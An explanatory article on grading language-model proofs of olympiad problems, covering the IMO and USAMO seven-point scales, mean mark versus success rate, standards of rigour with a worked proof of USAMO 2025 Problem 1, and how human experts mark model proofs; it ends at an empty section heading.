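# Grading language-model proofs of olympiad problems: completeness, rigour and near-zero success rates

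## Olympiad problems, the seven-point scale and what is counted as success

A mathematical olympiad is a contest for school students in which the answers are written proofs. Researchers and AI companies also set olympiad problems to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to test whether they can build a sound argument as well as reach the right number. In spring 2025, models scored close to zero. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave eleven models a new American olympiad paper, and seven earned less than 5% of the points. In July 2026, the best models earned full marks on that year's international olympiad. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reported this result for two Chinese companies' systems, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported it for the company's own Claude Opus 5.

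### The contests

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) began in Romania in 1959 with seven countries and now draws more than 110. Each country sends up to six contestants, all under 20 and not yet at university. They sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. Books and calculators are not allowed. Every problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. According to the IMO, only a few of the 600 or more contestants achieve this each year, and sometimes nobody does. In 2026, seven of the 666 contestants had perfect scores.

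A jury of team leaders chooses the problems and tries to make the difficulty rise in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. Problems 3 and 6, the last on each day, are usually the hardest. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) use these positions to label the difficulty of test problems they built at Google DeepMind. "IMO-Easy" means the level of Problem 1 or 4, "IMO-Medium" that of 2 or 5, and "IMO-Hard" that of 3 or 6. The actual difficulty can differ from the intended order. On the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for the 2026 United States team, two of the six members have 0 on Problem 2, while nobody has 0 on Problem 3.

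The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) follows the same format, with six proof problems over two days and nine hours. It comes near the end of a series of contests that the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs for high school students. One of the qualifying rounds is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a three-hour paper of 15 questions. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and contestants don't have to write proofs.

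In 2025, 308 students took the USAMO. *Report on the 54th Annual USA Mathematical Olympiad* (Bajnok, Berman and Treviño) lists how many of them earned each mark on each problem. The table groups those marks and adds the final answer where a problem has one.

| USAMO 2025 | Final answer | Papers handed in | 0 points | 1 to 6 points | 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | none | 308 | 58 | 89 | 161 |
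| Problem 2 | none | 272 | 153 | 75 | 44 |
| Problem 3 | which of two players wins | 185 | 154 | 13 | 18 |
| Problem 4 | none | 294 | 59 | 39 | 196 |
| Problem 5 | all even numbers | 286 | 63 | 149 | 74 |
| Problem 6 | none | 188 | 168 | 13 | 7 |

The easier problems did not follow the IMO's planned order, since more students solved Problem 4 than Problem 1 and more solved Problem 5 than Problem 2. Problems 3 and 6 were the hardest, as usual. Only 18 students solved Problem 3, and only seven solved Problem 6, a puzzle about sharing out cupcakes. These were strong students who had passed the qualifying rounds, so a low score on either problem is not unusual for a human.

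### What the seven points mean

Under the IMO's *Regulations*, every solution receives a whole-number mark out of 7. Before the contest, the jury approves a marking scheme for each problem, which lists the steps that earn or lose points. Partial progress can earn points, but full marks require a complete and correct argument.

In *Contest Rules FAQs*, the olympiad coach Evan Chen explains unofficially what the scores mean. Chen competed at the 2014 IMO and helped to mark Problem 5 in 2020. A 7 means that the contestant solved the problem. A 6 means a tiny slip that the contestant could have repaired, and a 5 means a small gap or mistake that is not central to the argument. The scale then jumps down to 2, which means a lot of genuine progress, while a 1 means some non-trivial progress. Special cases and pages of "busy work" earn 0.

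The marks 3 and 4 are rare at the USAMO because graders first decide whether a solution has all the main ideas. If it does, they start from 7 and take points off. If even one main idea is missing, they start from 0 and add a little. The 2025 marks fit Chen's description well. Across the six problems, graders gave a 3 or a 4 to 26 of the 1,533 papers students handed in, which is under 2%.

The points for separate steps also do not simply add up. Chen describes schemes for two-part problems in which either half alone earns 2 of the 7 points and both together earn all 7, which graders summarise as "2+2=7". When a scheme lists several useful opening observations, a contestant who makes all of them often gets points only for the best one.

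For good human contestants this makes the total a rough count of finished proofs. Chen puts it at 7 times the number of complete solutions, give or take some "pocket change". The 308 students of 2025 earned 4,454 points, about 14.5 each, and 3,500 of these came from solutions with full marks. Marks of 1 to 4 supplied 383 points, or 9%. The approximation fails for a contestant who finishes nothing, since the entire score is then partial credit. It is also less accurate at the IMO, where middling marks seem to be more common. In 2026, three of the six Americans got a 4 on Problem 3. One of their teammates scored 21, the equivalent of three complete solutions, by solving two problems and earning 7 points of partial credit on three others.

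### Three ways to test a model

The easiest way to test a model on mathematics is to compare its final answer with the known one. *MathArena* (2025), a project that runs models on new contests soon after the problems appear, does this for the AIME and similar exams. The model puts its answer in a marked box, and a program converts the answer to a symbolic expression and checks whether it equals the correct one. A language model separately makes the same comparison, and a person reviews any disagreements. These checks are needed because one answer can take many forms. Luong and colleagues give the example of "all real numbers except -4", which a crude comparison would reject if the answer key listed the same set as two intervals.

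What an answer-based test cannot detect is a bad argument for a right answer. USAMO 2025 shows how much that matters. Problem 3 concerns a game between two players, and the contestant must determine, with proof, who can force a win. A coin toss gets the answer right half the time, yet only 18 students earned full marks. In Problem 5 the contestant must find all positive integers $k$ for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{n}{i}^{k}$$

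is a whole number for every positive integer $n$. Take $n=2$ and the expression becomes $(2+2^k)/3$, which is whole exactly when $k$ is even. So one line of arithmetic rules out every odd $k$ and suggests the correct answer, "all even $k$". The work lies in proving that even $k$ succeeds for every $n$, not just for 2. Of the 286 students who handed in a paper, 129 got exactly 1 point, quite possibly for something close to that one line. An answer-based test would have given them full credit. The other four problems on the paper have no final answer at all, so it could not have used them unless somebody rewrote them first.

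The same models can score much higher on final-answer tests than on proof tests. In the *MathArena* results, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high setting got 91.7% on the 2025 AIME, against 84.4% for the top 1% of human participants, while no model reached 25% of the points on USAMO 2025. The AIME is a qualifying round for the USAMO, so part of the gap comes from harder problems rather than from having to write a proof instead of just finding an answer.

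The other extreme is formal proof, written in a language such as Lean that a computer checks step by step, so nobody has to judge whether a step follows. Failures are hard to interpret, because a model may have the right argument but lack the skill to express it in Lean. Petrov and colleagues point out that a minor error can invalidate an otherwise valid proof. The result is also pass or fail, with no equivalent of a 5 or a 2. Somebody also has to translate the problem into the formal language first, and if the translation is wrong, the computer checks a proof of a different statement.

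Marking the written proof comes closest to what the contest itself requires. It tests the argument, works for problems without a final answer, and lets the model write in ordinary mathematical prose. But the result depends on the marker. Anthropic calls the grading of such proofs "challenging and subjective", and a marker who overlooks a gap in a fluent text will pass an invalid proof. Expert time is also scarce, which keeps samples small. Petrov and colleagues used four experienced judges, with two marking each solution, to cover six problems. They also had to write their own marking schemes, because the USAMO does not release its schemes. Some groups give part of the marking to an automated grader, which is a language model instructed to mark proofs, but it can also make mistakes.

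### Attempts, mean marks and success rates

An attempt is one proof that a model writes in one run on one problem. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem in one run and fail it in another, and testers usually ask more than once. *MathArena*, Petrov and colleagues and Anthropic all took four attempts per problem, or 24 for a six-problem exam. Testers also need a rule for runs that end without a proof. Anthropic, for instance, reran an attempt at a lower effort setting if it reached the output length limit, which happened with one of Opus 5's 24 solutions.

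From the marks on a set of attempts a tester can compute two quite different things. The mean mark is the average number of points, partial credit included. The single-attempt success rate, or pass@1, is the share of attempts that earn full marks. Write $s$ for the success rate and $u$ for the average mark of the attempts that fall short of 7. Then, for each problem,

$$\text{mean mark} = 7s + (1-s)\,u.$$

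Because $u$ cannot be negative, the share of points is never lower than the share of complete proofs, and it is often much higher. On Problem 5, the students who handed in a paper earned 37% of the available points, but only 26% of them solved the problem.

The difference between the mean mark and the success rate matters most near zero. Five per cent of 42 is 2.1 points. A model can nearly reach that by earning 2 points for real progress on one problem and none on the other five. It can also get there with a few single points scattered over several runs. A mean mark of 5% is therefore compatible with any success rate from 0 to 5%.

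In Petrov and colleagues' results, Grok 3 and the original version of DeepSeek-R1 both averaged 2.0 points out of 42. Grok 3 produced one complete proof in 24 attempts, a solution to Problem 1, which earned seven of the eight points it collected over four runs. DeepSeek-R1 produced no complete proofs, and all its points were partial credit on Problems 1 and 4. The two models therefore have the same mean mark but different success rates, 4% for Grok 3 and 0% for DeepSeek-R1.

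Percentages in this literature can refer to points earned or problems solved. Luong and colleagues report that their best system earned 65.7% of the points on 30 hard proof problems, which does not necessarily mean it solved two thirds of them. *MathArena* uses pass@1 for its final-answer contests, where each answer is either right or wrong, so the two measures coincide.

A more generous measure is success in the best of $k$ attempts: the share of problems on which at least one of $k$ attempts earns full marks. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success would be $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p$ at 5%, that is about 19% for four attempts and 81% for 32. Real attempts are not independent. Petrov and colleagues found that a model would often try the same wrong strategy all four times, in which case more attempts help much less than the formula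 suggests. The measure also lets a human marker find the one good proof among 32, whereas a contestant has to know which one to hand in. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* credits Gemini 2.5 Pro with solving one IMO 2025 problem "in a best-of-4 setting", which leaves open how often a single attempt would have succeeded.

A multi-call system is a program that calls one or more models many times to write, check, revise and select proofs, then submits one. Only that proof is graded, though the system may have written dozens of drafts. Luong and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro both alone and inside such a system, designed by Huang and Yang. With the system, the model's share of the points rose from 55.2% to 69.5% on the easier half of their proof problems and from 17.6% to 24.8% on the harder half. Opus 5 earned full marks in 2026 without such a system. Anthropic gave it each problem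 with no tools and asked for a rigorous, self-contained proof.

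## What makes a proof complete and rigorous

To award full marks, a grader has to know when an argument is complete. That depends on several properties, which a good proof usually has together but a bad one can have only in part. A simple fact is enough to show how these properties differ: the square of an odd number always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. For instance, $7^2 = 49 = 6\cdot 8+1$.

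The proof is short. Write the odd number as $2m+1$. Its square is

$$(2m+1)^2 = 4m^2+4m+1 = 4m(m+1)+1.$$

Either $m$ or $m+1$ is even, so $4m(m+1)$ is a multiple of 8 and the remainder is 1.

### Correct, complete, rigorous, clear and plausible

A proof is correct if its statements are true and its inferences are valid. The proof as a whole is complete if it covers every case and every claim that the problem requires, and includes every step that the marking scheme demands. A step is rigorous if it follows from what the writer has already established, and the reason is either given or standard at the level of the contest. A proof is clear if a reader can follow it without having to reconstruct it. An argument is plausible if it has the form and tone of a proof, but it may still be wrong.

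Suppose a contestant calculates the first four odd squares, 1, 9, 25 and 49, notices that each is one more than a multiple of 8, and concludes that every odd square is. The conclusion is true, but the contestant has not proved it. Ed Barbeau explains in the University of Toronto's *Writing up solutions* that one counterexample can refute a general statement, but checking special cases cannot prove one if other cases remain.

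Another contestant expands the square to $4m^2+4m+1$, observes that the first two terms are multiples of 4, and stops. Every step is rigorous, but the proof is incomplete because it shows only that the square leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. This is weaker than the required claim about division by 8, since the number 5 leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 but 5 on division by 8. The missing observation about $m$ and $m+1$ is needed to prove the stronger claim.

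A third writes only "$(8q\pm1)^2=64q^2\pm16q+1$, $(8q\pm3)^2=64q^2\pm48q+9$, done". This is correct and includes all the calculations, but the reader has to work out that every odd number has one of these forms and that 9 is one more than 8. Real solutions can be hard to read in less extreme ways. *On Reading Solutions* (vEnhance, 2017), a blog post by Chen, compares two write-ups of a USAMO 2014 problem. The problem gives a polynomial $P(x)=x^4+ax^3+bx^2+cx+d$ with four real roots $x_1,\dots,x_4$ and $b-d\ge5$, and asks for the smallest possible product of the four numbers $x_j^2+1$. Both write-ups use the fact that this product equals $P(i)P(-i)$, which follows from $x^2+1=(x-i)(x+i)$, where $i$ is the square root of $-1$. Multiplied out, the product is $(a-c)^2+(b-d-1)^2$. The second square is at least 16 because $b-d\ge5$, and the product is exactly 16 when all four roots are 1. The better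 write-up states the answer, gives the example and then proves the bound. The worse one runs all this together, so the key identity is hard to spot. Graders don't take off points for style, but Chen warns that they give no points for things they cannot understand.

The last case is the most awkward for a grader. A contestant argues that $n^2-1$ is divisible by 8 for odd $n$ because it equals $(n-1)(n+1)$, both factors are even, and one of any two even numbers is divisible by 4. The conclusion is true and the text reads well, but the lemma is false, since neither 2 nor 6 is divisible by 4. Adding one word repairs the proof, because one of any two *consecutive* even numbers is divisible by 4. The original lemma would also imply that $(n-1)(n+3)$ is divisible by 8 for every odd $n$. That argument can't be repaired because its conclusion is false, as the product is 12 when $n=3$.

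When a proof relies on a lemma that is false as stated, a grader has to ask whether the argument holds once the lemma is corrected. Luong and colleagues describe a model's geometry proof whose "Key Lemma" omitted the condition that a certain segment has a fixed slope. The lemma was false as stated but easy to prove with the condition added, and the rest of the solution was complete. The human grader gave it 6 out of 7.

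### What a proof may leave out

Contestants rely on known results rather than proving everything from the axioms. Chen's rule of thumb for the USAMO and IMO is that a contestant may cite any well-known result that does not trivialise the problem, and should sketch a proof when in doubt. Barbeau is stricter, advising that a cited result should generally be more elementary than the problem.

These two rules can conflict. One problem at the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), a contest that Chen directed until 2025, was to find all $n$ such that $2^n-1$ has exactly $n$ divisors. One step needs the fact that $2^r+1$ is a square only when $r=3$. The marking scheme in Chen (2025), *Guidance for problem captains*, accepts a citation of Mihăilescu's theorem, which states that 8 and 9 are the only consecutive perfect powers. The citation fails Barbeau's test because the theorem is far deeper than the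 problem, but it passes Chen's because it settles only a side step and leaves the main work to the contestant.

How a contestant cites a result also matters. WSMA's *How to write a Solution*, a handout for student competitors, recommends the phrase "by a well known theorem" to those who have forgotten a theorem's name. Following this advice could have lost a contestant points on Problem 5 of the 2025 USEMO, whose solution uses a bound on the size of a set of points in terms of the sizes of its projections. Under the marking scheme in Chen (2025), *The 7th US Ersatz Math Olympiad*, a contestant could get this bound from the Loomis–Whitney inequality by stating the inequality accurately and showing that it implies the bound, but a bare reference to a "well-known result" did not count as a proof. An otherwise complete solution that did not prove the bound earned 5 points.

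Problem 2 of the same contest had a finer scale. If a solution depended on an unproved claim, graders normally treated the problem as unsolved and gave at most 3 points. They made exceptions for minor omissions and for claims that exactly stated a well-known theorem. A contestant who used such a theorem without properly citing it could still get 6 points if the grader could recognise it without doing further mathematics.

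The word "clearly" raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Chen says that when a contestant writes that something is easy to see, the grader has to ask whether the contestant knows why it is true or is "bluffing". If the reason is immediate, the word is harmless. Under the scheme for USEMO Problem 1, a contestant loses a point for cancelling a factor from both sides of an equation without justifying that it is nonzero, but if the factor is clearly nonzero, saying so is enough.

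Which steps count as immediate depends on the problem. Chen describes a very hard geometry problem whose solution consists of two lemmas, each about as difficult as an easy USAMO problem. The hard part is finding the lemmas, and an experienced student may regard their proofs as details. On an easy paper, either lemma could be the whole problem. Students often misjudge where the detail should go. In 2025, vEnhance complained of solutions that are "painfully verbose" about trivial steps and leave out critical details in the important parts. Petrov and colleagues found that models also called crucial steps trivial.

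### A complete proof of USAMO 2025 Problem 1

The first problem of USAMO 2025 shows how these standards apply to a full solution. The task is to prove that, for any positive integers $k$ and $d$, there is an $N$ such that for every odd $n>N$, all the digits of $n^k$ in base $2n$ are greater than $d$.

In base $2n$, the digits run from 0 to $2n-1$ and each place is worth $2n$ times the one to its right. Number the places from the right, starting with 0. To find digit $i$, divide $n^k$ by $(2n)^i$ and round down, which removes the $i$ digits to its right. Then take the remainder on division by $2n$, which keeps only the last digit of what is left:

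$$a_i=\left\lfloor \frac{n^k}{(2n)^i}\right\rfloor \bmod 2n.$$

This formula is exact but hard to bound, because a remainder can be anything from 0 to $2n-1$. It helps to swap the two operations, first keeping the last $i+1$ digits and then removing $i$ of them. Let $R$ be the remainder of $n^k$ on division by $(2n)^{i+1}$, so that $n^k=(2n)^{i+1}Q+R$ for some whole number $Q$. Dividing by $(2n)^i$ gives $2nQ+R/(2n)^i$. The first term is a multiple of $2n$, and the second is less than $2n$. Therefore

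$$a_i=\left\lfloor \frac{R}{(2n)^i}\right\rfloor.$$

The next task is to find $R$ for $i\le k-1$. Divide $n^{k-i-1}$ by $2^{i+1}$ and call the quotient $q$ and the remainder $c$. Multiplying $n^{k-i-1}=2^{i+1}q+c$ by $n^{i+1}$ gives

$$n^k=(2n)^{i+1}q+c\,n^{i+1}.$$

Because $c<2^{i+1}$, the last term is less than $(2n)^{i+1}$, so it is the remainder $R$. This is where the proof needs $n$ to be odd. A power of an odd number is odd, so $2^{i+1}$ cannot divide $n^{k-i-1}$, and $c$ is at least 1. It follows that

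$$a_i=\left\lfloor \frac{c\,n}{2^i}\right\rfloor\ge\left\lfloor \frac{n}{2^i}\right\rfloor.$$

The last step is to choose $N$. Since $n^k<(2n)^k$, $n^k$ has at most $k$ digits in base $2n$, so $i\le k-1$. Let $N=2^{k-1}(d+1)$. If $n>N$, then $n/2^i\ge n/2^{k-1}>d+1$ for every $i$, so every digit is at least $d+1$.

For example, with $k=2$ and $d=1$, the formula gives $N=4$, so $n=5$ should work. The base is 10 and $n^k$ is 25, whose digits 2 and 5 both exceed 1. The lower bounds $\lfloor5/2\rfloor=2$ and $\lfloor5/1\rfloor=5$ are exact here, but they are not always exact. For $n=7$ and $k=3$, the base is 14 and $n^k$ is $343=1\cdot196+10\cdot14+7$, so the digits are 1, 10 and 7, while the bounds are 1, 3 and 7.

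Chen (2025), *USAMO 2025 Solution Notes*, gives a similar proof, in which the remainder is also $c$ times a power of $n$. Chen remarks that the proof needs $c$ only to be at least 1, so it does not matter that $c$ is odd.

### Marking three attempts

Petrov and colleagues published their marking scheme for this problem. A solution earns 1 point for the formula that gives each digit, 3 for swapping the rounding and the remainder, 2 for the lower bound and 1 for choosing an $N$ that provably works. The last point depends on a proof that $n^k$ has at most $k$ digits. The three attempts below are invented to show how the scheme works.

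The first attempt computes the first three powers of 5 in base 10 and of 9 in base 18. The powers of 5 are written 5, 25 and 125, and the powers of 9 have digits (9), (4, 9) and (2, 4, 9). In every case digit $i$ is $\lfloor n/2^i\rfloor$. The attempt concludes from these small cases that the formula always holds, and takes $N=2^{k-1}(d+1)$.

That value of $N$ is right, but the pattern is false, as the middle digit of 343 in base 14 shows. The pattern would have been true as a lower bound, but the attempt doesn't prove any bound. The attempt scores 0. It misses the first point because it never gives the general formula for a digit, the next five because it has no argument that could earn them, and the last because it doesn't prove that $N$ is large enough.

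The second attempt follows the full proof but never uses that $n$ is odd. After swapping the operations, it correctly states that $R$ is a multiple of $n^{i+1}$, but then concludes that $R$ is at least $n^{i+1}$ without ruling out $R=0$. The same argument would apply to even $n$, where the result is false: when $n=4$ and $k=2$, $n^k=16$ is written 20 in base 8, so its last digit is 0. A larger $N$ doesn't help, since $n^k$ is a multiple of $2n$ whenever $n$ is even and $k\ge2$.

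The proof earns 4 points for the first two items of the scheme. It earns none for the lower bound, because the scheme requires a correct bound and this one does not follow from the argument. The choice of $N$ depends on that bound, so a strict grader would also withhold the last point and give a 4. A grader who gave the last point for counting the digits could defend a 5.

This mistake is easy to make, and the competition's organisers made it too. In their draft report, Bajnok and colleagues show that the quantity called $R$ here is divisible by $n^{i+1}$ and say it is "then at least" $n^{i+1}$. They do not explain why $R$ cannot be 0, and their solution never uses the fact that $n$ is odd. One more clause would fix their solution, but a grader who compared the second attempt with it line by line would find no gap in the attempt. Graders therefore need to check even an official solution before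 they rely on it.

The third attempt is the full proof without the line $n^k<(2n)^k$, so it takes $N=2^{k-1}(d+1)$ without explaining why $i$ stops at $k-1$. This matters because digit $i$ requires $n$ to be at least $2^i(d+1)$. If larger values of $n$ produced ever more digits, no single $N$ would work for all of them. Under the scheme, this omission explicitly loses the last point, so the mark is 6.

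| Item (points available) | Pattern from small cases | Oddness never used | Digits not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for each digit (1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Swapping rounding and remainder (3) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Lower bound (2) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Choice of $N$ (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (7) | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Only one of the 308 students at USAMO 2025 got a 4 on this problem. Under a scheme that added 1, 3, 2 and 1, anyone who completed only the first two items would have received a 4, so the official scheme probably divided the points differently.

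### Why marks cluster near 0 and 7

At USAMO 2025, 1,155 of the 1,533 papers students handed in (75%) got either 0 or 7. The clustering was even stronger at the 2025 USEMO, where 650 of the 834 marks (78%) were 0 or 7 and only five were 3 or 4.

One reason is that most problems have only a few main ideas, and a contestant who finds them can usually fill in the rest. Chen calls the jump from unsolved to solved the "ocean-crossing point", a phrase from a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. If someone blindfolds you in Boston, drives you around for twenty minutes and tells you that you are in Beijing, you can doubt it without checking the street signs, because you never crossed an ocean. A long solution in which nothing difficult happens deserves the same suspicion.

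The other reason is that the people who write marking schemes want it that way. Chen's guidance is for problem captains, who each write the scheme for one problem. A captain first tries to solve the problem, then reads the official solutions and some student papers. The captain lists the milestones, the weaker results that students might reach, the claims they might guess without proof and the mistakes they might make in nearly complete solutions. The captain then assigns each item a point value, preferably after discussion with the other graders, to keep the marking about equally generous across the six problems.

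Chen wants incomplete solutions to earn little, typically no more than 2 points. Otherwise a contestant who has solved nothing could collect enough points for fragments to beat someone who has solved a problem. In *Against exploitable rubrics* (vEnhance, 2024), Chen adds that generous schemes will lead contestants to search hard problems for easy points and write down every special case, with no intention of solving anything. The usual argument for generosity is that very low scores discourage students. Chen has some sympathy with this on the easiest problems but would rather set more easy problems than give more partial credit.

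Two of Chen's rules are especially relevant to plausible but incomplete proofs. Graders should not give a point for mentioning a theorem, only for applying it to the right object and drawing the conclusion. They may also deduct a point for omitting a step even if including it earns none. In USEMO 2025 Problem 6, a contestant had to use the fact that two polynomials have no common roots. Proving this fact earned 0 points on its own, but an otherwise complete solution lost 1 point for leaving it out.

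Luong and colleagues build the clustering into their scale for marking models. It has four levels:

| Level | Points | Quality of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | fully correct, rigorous and complete |
| Almost | 6 | almost correct, with minor errors |
| Partial | 1 | mostly incorrect, with some relevant results |
| Incorrect | 0 | completely incorrect or irrelevant |

Luong and colleagues' instructions to an automated grader define the levels more precisely. A 6 requires a sound core argument and allows small gaps in logic, but not unjustified claims or missing proofs of major parts. A 1 requires substantial progress that the guidelines for that problem explicitly mention, so restating the problem in new notation gets no marks. A discarded false start does not lower the mark if the solution ends with a complete proof. Human experts may give any whole number from 0 to 7. Luong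 and colleagues sort those marks into the four levels, counting 4 to 6 as Almost and 1 to 3 as Partial.

On this scale, the pattern from small cases is Incorrect and the proof that omits the digit count is Almost. The proof that never uses oddness is harder to grade. Its core argument is sound and one clause would fill the gap, which suggests a 6. But it doesn't justify the claim that $R$ is not zero, and the result is false without that claim. A grader who considers the claim a major part of the proof would have to give a 1, because the automated grader's scale has no grade between 1 and 6.

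### Rigour as a convention

Rigour may seem to be only what a particular community agrees to accept, since a proof can lose anywhere from 1 to 6 points for one missing clause, and there is good evidence for this view. Chen writes that strictness about small errors and generosity with partial credit vary "dramatically" between competitions and countries, partly because of national culture. The United States is among the least generous, while the IMO gives points more freely. Customs also change over time, and Chen reports that IMO schemes have increasingly split the 7 points into parts that are added together. Luong and colleagues accept that deciding whether a claim has enough justification is "inherently subjective".

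A marking scheme resolves much of this objection by fixing the convention for one contest. Graders could debate whether a solution to Problem 1 should have to prove that $n^k$ has at most $k$ digits, but once the scheme requires it, they only need to check whether the proof is there. The scheme cannot cover every solution, and Chen does not expect it to determine every mark algorithmically. For solutions that do not fit, one captain decides all the cases on that problem, which keeps the decisions consistent even if another captain would have chosen differently.

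A convention can decide how much of a true argument a contestant has to write down, but it cannot make a false step true. Whatever a country's conventions, the number 16 is written as 20 in base 8, and an argument that works equally well for even $n$ is missing something.

The choice of marking scheme still matters when people compare models with students. Petrov and colleagues marked the models with their own scheme, while the students' marks came from the official one. A 7 should mean nearly the same under both, but a 4 on Problem 1 may not, because the two schemes may reward different parts of a proof.

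## How human experts grade model proofs

Two experts can give the same proof different marks even when they use the same marking scheme. The IMO has an elaborate procedure to prevent this, and groups that test language models have copied parts of it.

### Coordination at the IMO

The IMO calls its marking process coordination. Under the IMO's *General Regulations*, the host provides a chief coordinator for the whole contest and, for each problem, a problem captain and a group of coordinators. The contestant's team leader and deputy leader read each script, and the coordinators read it independently. Two coordinators then meet the leader and deputy to agree on a mark and sign a form. If they can't agree, the case goes to the problem captain, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the jury, which sets the mark. For the host country's own contestants, the leader and deputy of the country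 that proposed the problem coordinate the scripts, with the captain's help.

Contestants write in their own languages, so the leader translates where necessary and then makes the best honest case for the student's work. In *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025), Chen, who was a coordinator in both years, repeats a joke that the leaders are defence attorneys and the coordinators are prosecutors, but adds that the meetings are a lot friendlier. Joseph Myers, who attended the 2025 contest, gives a similar account in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), a thread on a chat forum for Lean users. He says leaders are good at asking for points for anything that vaguely resembles an item in the marking scheme, while coordinators are good at refusing such requests and applying the same standard to every script. Coordinators also point out marks that a leader has missed.

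Coordinators have to write the scheme before they see any scripts, which Chen calls one of the hardest parts of the job. Chen's problem in 2024 asked how many attempts a snail needs to guarantee crossing a grid with hidden monsters. The coordinators spent most of a day on the first draft of the scheme. They described every strategy that uses the smallest number of attempts, so they knew in advance what a correct solution had to look like. The scheme had items labelled A to K, but only two mattered for almost all scripts. These were worth 1 point each, one for the main idea in the easier case and one for the main idea in the harder case, and most scripts got 0, 1 or 7.

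The 2025 problem was less predictable. It concerned functions $f$ on the positive integers for which $f(a)$ always divides $b^a-f(b)^{f(a)}$, and contestants had to find the smallest constant $c$ such that $f(n)\le cn$ for all such functions. The coordinators argued at length about one deduction that, as far as Chen remembers, no script needed. They did not prepare for students whose example function was correct except that $f(2)=8$, which fails when $a=b=2$ because 8 does not divide $4-8^8$. They also did not plan for students who got too small a value of $c$ through a minor, fixable slip. The scheme was also harsh, and Chen had to call over the problem captain several times to assure a leader that it really was that strict.

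Chen read about 100 scripts for that problem. Since more than 600 students take part, several pairs of coordinators have to mark the same problem, and the scheme and the captain keep them consistent. The procedure seems to settle nearly all disputes early. In 2024, no case came close to needing a jury decision.

The official IMO marking schemes are confidential, so companies and universities cannot use them to mark models' proofs. Myers considers this an obstacle to comparing models with students. In Jiang's thread, Myers proposes that the coordinators who marked the students' scripts on a problem should also mark the models' scripts. Under this proposal, a model that makes many attempts should itself select which to submit, and the coordinators should not have to read much more than a human would write.

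### The protocol for USAMO 2025

Petrov and colleagues had no official solutions or marking schemes for USAMO 2025, so they collected solutions from the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a website popular with olympiad students. Their judges checked these solutions, then used them to write a marking scheme for each problem. The checking was worthwhile because even the organisers' draft solution to Problem 1 has a gap.

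All four judges had either been on their country's IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for it. They received written instructions and then did a trial run on three problems from USAMO 2024, which revealed some small misunderstandings. The models received a prompt stating that human judges would grade the answer, that it should include every step, and that merely stating the result would not be enough.

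Each judge marked three problems, and each problem had two judges. Eleven models attempted every problem four times, so each judge marked 132 proofs. The judges worked independently, using the marking scheme, and wrote down their reasons for each mark, including any partial credit. Petrov and colleagues published these notes, so readers can see which steps a judge accepted or rejected.

To keep the judges from favouring a particular model, the researchers anonymised the proofs, removed the models' preliminary reasoning and converted everything to PDF. This worked fully for only six of the eleven models. The researchers added the other five (Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and the May version of DeepSeek-R1) after the initial grading, and the judges could partly tell where those proofs came from. These five models produced 120 of the 264 proofs and included the four highest scorers. The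 judges may have expected more from newer models and read their proofs more generously. This could affect a few points of partial credit but is unlikely to explain the whole difference in scores. For example, the May version of DeepSeek-R1 got full marks from both judges on all four attempts at Problem 1, while the original version averaged half a point.

Petrov and colleagues modelled their double marking on the IMO's, but the model had no team leader to argue its case and point out valid ideas that a judge had missed. The published scores are also averages of the two judges' marks, while the IMO requires a single agreed mark. If one judge gives a proof 7 and the other gives it 0, it scores 3.5, which neither judge thinks it deserves. Petrov and colleagues do not report how often their judges agreed.

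### Unexpected routes and untidy proofs

A scheme built from known solutions is hard to apply to a proof that takes a different route. In the scheme for Problem 1, for instance, 1 point is for a formula that gives each digit by rounding and taking a remainder, and 3 points are for swapping those two operations. A contestant could solve the problem without doing either. Let $R$ again be the number formed by the last $i+1$ digits of $n^k$ in base $2n$. As the full proof showed, $R$ is a positive multiple of $n^{i+1}$ when $n$ is odd. The leading digit of $R$ is $a_i$ (which may be 0), so $R$ must be less than $(a_i+1)(2n)^i$. Hence

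$$n^{i+1}\le R<(a_i+1)(2n)^i,$$

and dividing by $(2n)^i$ gives $a_i+1>n/2^i$. The same choice of $N$ as before then makes every digit greater than $d$.

This proof deserves 7 points, provided it also shows that $n^k$ has at most $k$ digits. A grader who followed the scheme literally would find no formula and no swap, and would give it 3. Petrov and colleagues avoided this by letting judges award points where appropriate when a proof did not fit the scheme. That works well for a complete proof, since the judge only has to decide whether the argument is valid. It is harder when the proof is incomplete. Suppose a contestant shows that $R$ is a positive multiple of $n^{i+1}$ and stops there. Looking only at the last $i+1$ digits serves the same purpose as the swap, so one judge might give 3 points for it, while another might give none because the contestant never related $R$ to the digit.

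On Problem 4, a geometry problem, nine of the 44 attempts were correct, and all nine used algebraic calculation instead of the geometric insights that olympiad solutions often use. Judges can give full marks to such unusual proofs, but checking them takes longer. A geometric proof may have a few key claims that an expert can recognise quickly, but a long calculation has to be checked line by line because any error can invalidate everything after it.

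Untidy proofs also take time to grade, because a judge can't stop reading at the first failed idea when a later one may succeed or earn a point. The judge has to read the whole text even to give it a 0. Petrov and colleagues found that o3-mini and o1-pro generally wrote clearly, but QwQ and Flash-Thinking, an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0, often mixed several unrelated ideas in one solution. In one attempt at Problem 6, Flash-Thinking tried to turn the cupcakes into a network, switched to a theorem about matchings, went back to networks and then tried matchings again. It wrote that further investigation was needed and gave the final answer as "Yes", although the problem was to prove a statement.

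Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that their six problems were too few to rank models with similar scores, and that marking many more proofs would take more judges and time.

### Two gold-medal claims

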